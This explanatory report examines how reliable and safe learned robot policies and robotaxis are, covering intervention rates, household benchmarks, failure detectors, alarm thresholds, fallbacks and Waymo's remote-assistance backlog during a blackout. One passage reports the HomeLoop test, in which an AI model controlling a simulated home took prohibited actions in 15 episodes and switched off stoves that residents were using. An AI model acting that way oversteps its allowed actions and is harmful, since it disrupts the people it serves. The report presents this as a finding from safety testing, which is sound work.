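Retries can greatly raise this figure. If the robot notices every failure and tries once more with the same 98% chance of success, only one step in 2,500 fails permanently, and the whole job succeeds 98% of the time. But a retry can't undo some failures, such as a broken glass. If half of all failures are irreversible, the robot completes the job only about 60% of the time, and further retries add less than one percentage point. Retries also help less when both attempts fail for the same reason, such as a glass too wide for the gripper.

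A video of one success provides little evidence of reliability. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes a Figure AI humanoid that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions. The company gave no error rates. A robot that succeeded at only 95% of such actions would still complete the sequence about once in 23 attempts.

Benchmarks of long household tasks give very different results. *PAIR* (2026) surveyed people about what they would ask a household robot to do, and their requests needed 9.9 subtasks on average. None of six vision-language-action policies completed any of the 120 test episodes. They put objects where they belonged in only 1.2% of cases, mostly because they had already failed to pick up the object or open the appliance door. In its developers' tests on BEHAVIOR 2026, a set of 100 simulated household tasks,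 a system combining several models fully succeeded in 454 of 1,000 episodes, according to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026). A single model succeeded in 27%. The two benchmarks differ too much in tasks and training to compare directly, but even the better system failed in more than half of its episodes.

### Measuring continuous work

A factory manager needs to know how much work a robot does in an hour and how often someone has to help it. The usual measures are tasks completed per hour, interventions per hour, and mean time between interventions, which is running time divided by the number of interventions. Recovery time, or how long a person takes to get the robot working again, matters just as much. A robot that runs for 30 minutes between interventions loses about 6% of its shift if each recovery takes two minutes, but a third if each takes 15 minutes.

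As with driverless cars, intervention counts need a fixed rule for when people step in. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper from Tommoro Robotics, sets one for an hour-long test. A humanoid takes an object from each of two bins and drops both into an open box moving past on a conveyor. It then repeats the task with the bins as it left them. An intervention occurs when the robot exceeds its time limit or an operator has to stop it. Staff also shuffle the objects after five interventions in a row, and refill a nearly empty bin after three failures in a row.

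The table shows the results. The numbers of interventions follow from the published times.

| Policy | Training data | Tasks completed in an hour | Interventions | Mean time between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Standard | 19 | 78 | 46 seconds |
| GR00T N1.5 | Standard | 33 | 67 | 54 seconds |
| GR00T N1.5 | Continuous | 63 | 46 | 78 seconds |
| π0.5 | Continuous | 79 | 38 | 95 seconds |
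| Habilis-β | Continuous, with faster movements | 124 | 26 | 137 seconds |

Standard demonstrations stop after each success, so they rarely show the untidy scene in which the next cycle begins. The continuous data include operators repeating the task without a reset, as well as unstructured handling of objects. Tommoro emphasises that Habilis-β completed 6.5 times as many tasks as π0.5 trained on standard data. When trained on continuous data, π0.5 completed 79 tasks, which reduces the advantage to about 1.6 times. Some of the remaining advantage probably comes from faster movements, since only Habilis-β learned from demonstrations that Tommoro had sped up.

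Even the best policy needed help about every two minutes, or once for every five completed tasks. The test lasted only an hour, and 26 interventions in that time are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 17 to 38 an hour. The test was also not independent, because Tommoro was evaluating its own product.

The mean time between interventions can fall even when a robot improves. In simulation, faster movements raised Habilis-β's output from 251 to 573 tasks an hour and its success rate from 76.8% to 78.5%. Its mean time between interventions fell from 72 seconds to 39 because it made more attempts and so failed more often per hour. A robot that never moved would still average 20 seconds between interventions, because the three simulated tasks had time limits of 15, 15 and 30 seconds. GR00T N1.5 with standard data averaged 20.4 seconds and succeeded in 0.5% of attempts.

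For safety, the count of interventions should also separate timeouts from emergency stops, because a timeout is usually harmless, while an emergency stop may have prevented a collision.

### When the hardware wears

Some problems take more than an hour to appear. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays mahjong against three people. The robot played 122 games, 109 of them without intervention. In ten others someone gave minor help, such as moving a tile, and the remaining three ended in errors that nobody could undo.

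The robot grasped tiles 99.2% of the time on the first attempt and 99.8% after retries. Touch sensors detected bad grips, and the robot updated its record of the game only after confirming that a move had worked. A game took about 21 actions, so completing 89% of games without help corresponds to a success rate of about 99.5% per action.

Zhao and colleagues observed one robot and found that hardware caused 11 of the recorded failures, while errors in perception or reasoning caused nine. Minor hardware errors became noticeably more frequent after about 20,000 seconds (five and a half hours) of continuous operation in a day. A robot working an eight-hour shift would pass that threshold, but short laboratory trials would almost never reach it. The threshold may be quite different for another design.

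### What do the sellers publish?

Figures from real jobs cover much longer periods, but nearly all come from companies that sell the robots. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, collects several of them. Sacra, an investment research firm, gives data on Figure's robots at a BMW plant, and Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026) covers a live broadcast by Figure.

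| Robot and job | Published time or output | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| DYNA-1, folding napkins | 24 hours, more than 850 napkins | None |
| DYNA's robot, folding towels for a commercial laundry | Three months, more than 200,000 towels | No public count found |
| Figure 02, loading car parts | More than 1,250 hours over 11 months, more than 90,000 parts | No public count found |
| Figure's fleet, sorting parcels | More than 80 hours | None |
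| Loki Robotics, cleaning campuses and offices | Eight-hour shifts for more than six months | Many unusual cases needed teleoperation; no count |

DYNA's robot folded napkins for 24 hours without an intervention, which is impressive for a learned policy. By the 3/n rule, this supports the claim that it can run for at least eight hours, or one working shift, between interventions on average. However, napkins are uniform, and a badly folded one doesn't injure anyone. The laundry accepted 99% of the towels, so it may have rejected about 2,000.

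At BMW, Figure's robots handled 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or 72 an hour. Figure redesigned the electronics in their forearms and wrists after repeated trouble, which is consistent with the mahjong robot's hardware problems. In the parcel broadcast, Figure didn't disclose how many parcels the robots misplaced or how many robots were working at any moment. A fleet can also run without interventions if a fresh robot replaces each one that has a problem, so a buyer would need results for each robot.

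Specialised warehouse robots have the strongest record. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that these robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Even at 99.9%, an arm that picks 500 items an hour fails about once every two hours. Amazon's Vulcan arm calls a person when it cannot handle an item, and it works in an area that people don't enter.

Humanoids have had much less commercial use. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics had three robots at its flagship customer and $174,362 of revenue in the first half of 2026. It also cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide last year but only a few thousand are working.

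### Household tasks under changed conditions

Lighting and the robot's position can be kept constant in a factory, but usually not in a home. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, tested how much such changes matter in simulated kitchens. They first ran GR00T N1.5 on 16 household tasks under normal conditions and kept only the four in which it succeeded at least 12 times in 20: soaking a pan, rinsing a sink, washing lettuce and stacking bowls in a cabinet. Of two other policies, one succeeded only once in 40 attempts and the other twice, so Wang and colleagues did not test them further.

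They then repeated each rollout, changing one thing and keeping everything else identical, including the random numbers the policy used. Under normal conditions the policy succeeded in 73.8% of rollouts. The table gives its success rate after each change, based on 80 rollouts per cell.

| Change | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer light | 72.5% | 76.3% | 71.3% |
| External camera turned by up to 2, 6 or 10 degrees | 73.8% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
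| Robot starts slightly out of position | 66.3% | 58.8% | 47.5% |
| Blurred images | 55.0% | 22.5% | 0.0% |

The strong change in starting position was typically about 10 centimetres in each direction and 10 degrees of turn. A robot that has just driven across a kitchen could easily stop that far out of place.

The mild camera change left the success rate at exactly 73.8%, but matching the rollouts showed that four of the 80 went from success to failure and four from failure to success. If nudging the camera stopped a home robot from rinsing the sink, its owner would still have a problem even if the robot got better at stacking bowls.

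The stage at which a robot fails also matters, because an early failure will often leave the kitchen as it was, whereas a later one may leave the tap running or a bowl on the edge of a shelf. The medium camera change and the mild blur both lowered success to 55.0%, but 36% of the new failures with blur came before the robot had completed the first stage of the task, compared with 19% with the camera change. Wang and colleagues recorded how far the robot got but not the state of the room afterwards, and they caution that nobody has checked the results on a real robot.

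### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure ran the largest published test of a humanoid in unfamiliar homes. In September 2026 it reported results for Helix 2.5, its latest policy, in 30 rented homes around San Francisco. The robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, make a bed, or fold a towel and place it in a basket. Figure had trained the policy on these three tasks elsewhere but had collected no data in the 30 homes or with the objects used there, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese news report *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. A rollout counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task without a safety intervention.

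Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 rollouts (56%), according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). An otherwise identical version without pretraining on Figure's large collection of recorded human activity succeeded in 9%, which is strong evidence that the pretraining helped. The rules were stricter than those of many laboratory tests.

The 56% success rate is less certain than it would be with 420 independent rollouts, because each home supplied about 14 of them. Independent rollouts would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but a modest correlation of 0.2 between rollouts in the same home would raise it to about 9. At 56% per task, a robot asked to do all three tasks would complete them in about 18% of homes, assuming the outcomes are independent. The success rate also doesn't distinguish a toy left on the floor from a movement that someone had to stop, and a family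 would want to know how often someone had to stop the robot.

Other companies have published less systematic evidence. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and that the company gives success rates of 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. They consider folding laundry and tidying a bedroom the household tasks closest to practical use. As of February 2026, they had found no robot that could clean a whole kitchen.

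### Who has a humanoid at home?

The best-known household humanoid on sale is NEO, made by the Norwegian-American company 1X. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) gives its price as $20,000, or $499 a month, and reports that 1X planned to bring it to American homes in late 2026, with operators controlling it at first. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) described it as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

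1X says that a company expert remotely supervises NEO during chores it can't yet do alone, but MIT Technology Review says the robot still needs a remote operator for most tasks. Both accounts appear in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), which adds that makers of household humanoids have not disclosed how many they have shipped. Figures for the share of NEO's working hours that involve teleoperation also appear not to be public.

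Teleoperation makes the robot useful sooner, but the connection can fail while the robot is holding something heavy, and a stranger can see into the home.

There seem to be no public independent safety tests of household humanoids, and no public reports of one injuring a customer. The lack of injury reports offers little reassurance, because it is not known whether many of these robots are in use or whether anyone publishes their accidents. American companies must report dangerous defects in consumer products to a federal agency, but most of those reports stay confidential, unlike the crash reports for driverless cars. In November 2025 Figure's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, alleged in a lawsuit that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had gashed a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed Gruendel for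 poor performance.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

A limit on a robot's force protects a child from a hard push but not from being gently handed a knife, because that danger depends on the object and who receives it. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published ASIMOV, a set of tests that measure whether AI models recognise such hazards. They used other AI models to generate many dangerous situations from hospital injury reports and pictures of real scenes. The tested model is given a description or an image and judges whether an action is acceptable. Its score is the share of its judgements that agree with people's. The best score in the original paper was 84.3%, achieved by a model given a list of safety rules generated from the same kind of data. A second version later that year added videos in which a safe scene becomes dangerous, to test whether models detect the danger in time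 to intervene.

Even a higher score could be too low for daily use. Suppose a household robot's safety model checks 1,000 possible actions a week, five of them dangerous, and correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous actions and 90% of the harmless ones. On average, it will allow one dangerous action every two weeks and block about 100 harmless ones every week, so the family may well turn it off.

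Recognising a hazard in a test is also easier than avoiding one while moving. The test supplies the relevant scene and a question about it, whereas a robot has to notice a child while its camera moves and its own arm blocks part of the view. The model being tested may be separate from the policy that moves the arm, in which case a correct answer has no effect unless the two are connected. The right answer can change during a movement. Handing a knife to an adult is acceptable until a toddler reaches for it, and by then the arm may be halfway through a two-second action chunk.

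*HomeLoop* (2026) tests an AI model's actions, rather than its answers, as it controls a robot and household devices in simulated homes. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, took no prohibited actions in the main test house. In ten other homes, it took prohibited actions in 15 episodes, and in seven of the eight homes with a cooking task it switched off the stove while a resident was using it. Switching off an unattended stove is sensible, so the model's mistake was misjudging the situation. Its overall success rate was 42% in the other homes, compared with 60% for the same mix of tasks in the main house.

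Testers could use a blunt knife and a child-sized dummy to measure how well a real robot avoids a child. After asking the robot to pass the knife to an adult, they would move the dummy into its path at different moments and record how close the blade came.

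## Can a robot detect that it is failing and stop safely?

A robot handing someone a knife can stop safely for a toddler only if it detects the trouble, detects it early enough, chooses a suitable fallback and carries it out. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed about 66% of the time. Timing is often the tightest constraint. Suppose the arm moves at half a metre a second, the detector needs half a second of images and a tenth of a second of computing, and the arm takes another tenth of a second to brake. The blade then travels about 33 centimetres after the toddler comes into view before it stops.

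### What can a detector measure?

Many detectors flag unfamiliar input. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built one from two small neural networks. They left one network with random weights and trained the other to copy its outputs on data from successful rollouts. The outputs nearly match on familiar scenes and diverge on unfamiliar ones, so the gap between them serves as a warning score. This approach can give false alarms because a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene. For example, a new pan in the background may raise the score without affecting the task.

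Other detectors measure disagreement among the policy's own predictions. FIPER, the full system from the same paper, combines the unfamiliar-input score with a disagreement score. The policy generates many possible movements from the same images, and FIPER measures their entropy instead of their average spread. A policy that could go around a jug on either side produces two tight clusters of movements, and the average spread can be large even though both clusters are fine.

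In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), Römer, Seeliger and colleagues trained two copies of a policy on the same data in different orders and compared their predictions to detect failures. Across simulated and real tests, this method raised false alarms in 19% of successful rollouts, compared with 42% and 46% for two detectors of unfamiliar input. However, the published averages imply that it caught only about 63% of failures. The extra copy also made each prediction take about 1.5 times as long. No method that relies on comparing predictions can detect a mistake on which they all agree, such as keeping the arm still when it should move.

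Developers can also train a detector on past failures, but collecting those failures can damage the robot or its surroundings. The detector also depends on how the failures are labelled. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, criticise an earlier detector whose training data marked every moment of a failed rollout as a failure, including the start, when the arm was still behaving normally. In their examples, its alarms came too early or too late. They instead score each moment automatically for signs such as a frozen arm or consecutive predictions that contradict each other. People then mark where the failure began, but only in the rollouts that leave the detector most uncertain. Ma and colleagues tested this only in simulation.

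### How well do detectors work on real robots?

The evidence from real robots is promising but limited. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tested monitors that read signals inside the policy. On a task at a stove, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in eight successful attempts. Its median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. Operators typically stepped in about two seconds after a failure began, so the usual alarm came at roughly the start of the failure.

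With so few attempts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 39% to 94%, and the false-alarm rate from under 1% to 53%. On a second task, which used cups, the best monitor detected 8 of 14 failures. It detected all six that happened on the second cup but none of the four on the first, because those four attempts ended before the arm reached any state the monitor had learned. A different monitor was best on each task, so a developer who had to choose one in advance might do worse.

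Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested FIPER on two real tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. They report a balanced accuracy of 85% for the rope and 96% for the chair. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that set off no alarm. When FIPER caught a failure, it did so on average about a third of the way into the time limit for the rope and a quarter of the way for the chair. These figures come from only 20 test rollouts per task.

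The usual scoring can make a failure detector seem more useful than it is. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts an alarm at any point in a failed rollout as a detection, even if it comes too late to help. The researchers also ran their detectors on recorded rollouts, so the alarms could not stop the robot.

Elapsed time can also inflate a monitor's score, because failed rollouts often continue until the time limit while successful ones end early. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites an experiment in which a program that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. In the same experiment, another monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance, once the researchers controlled for how much of each rollout it had seen.

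### Setting the alarm threshold

Every detector needs a threshold above which its score sets off an alarm. Developers often choose it by conformal prediction. They record n normal rollouts, note the highest warning score in each, and sort these scores from lowest to highest. To limit false alarms to a share a, they take the score at rank

(n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.

With n = 99 and a = 0.05, this is 100 × 0.95, or the 95th score. A new normal rollout is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions around the 99 recorded scores. Only five of those positions are above the 95th score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This is an average over possible sets of recordings. For any one set of 99, the true rate will usually be between about 2% and 10%.

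The method needs at least 19 normal rollouts to limit the false-alarm rate to 5%. With ten, the strictest possible limit is one in 11, or about 9%. Both of the studies led by Römer used ten successful rollouts for each real task. Some developers skip the "+ 1". *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) does so and treats its limit as approximate. With ten rollouts and a 10% limit, skipping it means taking the ninth score instead of the tenth, which doubles the expected false-alarm rate from 9% to 18%.

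The guarantee holds only if new rollouts come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists several things that break this assumption in use, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behaviour. If a developer records the normal rollouts in daylight, scores may rise every evening and set off constant alarms. Failures are also more likely under distribution shift, so the guarantee lapses when a dependable alarm matters most. Even without such a shift, it doesn't limit missed failures, because the calculation uses no failed rollouts.

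FIPER was tested on five simulated and real tasks. Most test rollouts had changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures caught | False alarms in successful rollouts | Average alarm time, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores exceed a conformal threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores exceed a more sensitive threshold without a guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
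| Either score exceeds the more sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The conformal threshold produced false alarms in 16% of successful rollouts, above the limits of 1% to 10% used in the tests, probably mainly because the conditions had changed. Römer, Kobras and colleagues also used the same rollouts to train a detector and to set its threshold, which violates the method's mathematical assumptions. The rule that caught every failure is useless as a predictor because it also raised an alarm in almost every successful rollout.

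### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 rollouts fail, and a detector catches 90% of the failures and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. It flags 90 of the 100 failures, but also 495 of the 9,900 successes, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are real.

Laboratory tests hide this problem because they contain so many failures. If half the rollouts failed, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. In the original example, catching every failure would raise the share of real alarms only from 15% to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 65%. With the rates in the second row of the table, only one alarm in 39 would be real.

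If 1,000 arms each attempted 20 tasks an hour, the detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 1,170 alarms an hour, of which 180 would be real failures. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 39 people working without a break. It therefore makes sense for a robot to respond to a weak warning with a minor, reversible action, such as slowing down or taking another look, and to save drastic fallbacks for strong evidence.

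### Choosing a fallback

The right fallback depends on what the machine is doing when the alarm goes off.

| Robot | Possible fallback | What must still work | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Pull over and park | Steering, brakes, sensors and a free space | The car stops in a lane or blocks an ambulance |
| Surgical robot | Hold the tissue gently until the surgeon takes over | Motors and control of force | Letting go restarts bleeding, or a rigid grip tears tissue that moves with the patient's breathing |
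| Balancing robot | Crouch or sit down, then cut the power | Power and balance for a few seconds | The robot falls on someone if the power goes first |
| Fenced factory arm | Brake and cut the power | Brakes | The arm drops what it is holding |

Most of these fallbacks are themselves skilled movements. A car that can no longer detect its lane cannot rely on the same faulty perception to find a parking space, so its fallback needs some sensing and control that don't depend on the part that failed. Testers should also trigger each fallback at awkward moments, such as when a humanoid has one foot in the air.

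### Controllers that override the policy

An overriding controller is a simple program that checks each movement the learned policy outputs and replaces any that would leave the robot no safe way to stop. It does not need to predict failures, and engineers can prove how it behaves without analysing the policy.

For example, suppose a wheeled robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, and a person is standing 1 metre ahead. The controller allows a speed v only if

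0.2v + v²/4 ≤ 1,

which gives a maximum of about 1.64 metres a second. If the controller must also assume that the person could start walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the maximum falls to 0.59. The robot then moves at about a third of the speed whenever someone is that close, even if the person never takes a step. The cost can also be an unfinished task, as in the rabbit operation that a safety program stopped before the learned policy could act.

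The proof holds only if its assumptions do. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, describe such controllers as rigorous when engineers have an accurate model of how the machine moves, but find formal support weak for long tasks with a lot of physical contact. Braking is much easier to describe with an equation than a hand squeezing a wet glass. The controller also can't protect a person the sensors miss. Each override may put the robot in a position that no demonstration covers, so the policy needs testing with the controller switched on.

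### When every car asks for help at once

A robot that is unsure whether to continue can ask a person, but the number of people available is limited. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Assistants can be too busy to answer, and they can give wrong answers, as one did about a school bus in Austin. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

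On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they can go. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars detected the first dark lights at about noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion.

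The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The company then told its cars to pull over and park so it could bring them back in waves, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

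The city's account supports the main points. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* says that Waymo told a hearing in March 2026 that a surge in requests had delayed its responses. It also says that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. But The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's head of emergency management told the hearing that problems began almost immediately, which is hard to reconcile with several quiet hours. Her department called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

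SFCTA also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused cars with stops. Waymo's filing lists 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, which fits the city's count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. They also crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections successfully. The safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

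A simplified calculation with partly invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can back up. Suppose 70 assistants take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 140 a minute. If the rest of the fleet uses 50 of those, 90 a minute are left for 800 cars in a blackout. If each of these cars needs help after every four minutes of driving, the assistants can't keep up. Each car then gets an answer only once every 8.9 minutes and spends about 4.4 of those minutes in the queue, so roughly half the cars are waiting at any moment. If the cars needed help half as often, the wait would fall to about 24 seconds.

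Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have to move particular cars first. This is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there ask for help less often. These changes address the cause of the queue, but asking less often removes a check, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars judge dark intersections correctly without it. A time limit would also help, because a car that gets no answer within, say, 30 seconds could look for a place to park while it still has room to move.

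Cars can also become unable to carry out a fallback if they wait too long. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing.

In November 2026 Waymo again paused its whole San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later it paused the service again, before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Pausing in advance works for storms that forecasters can predict, but the substation fire came without warning.
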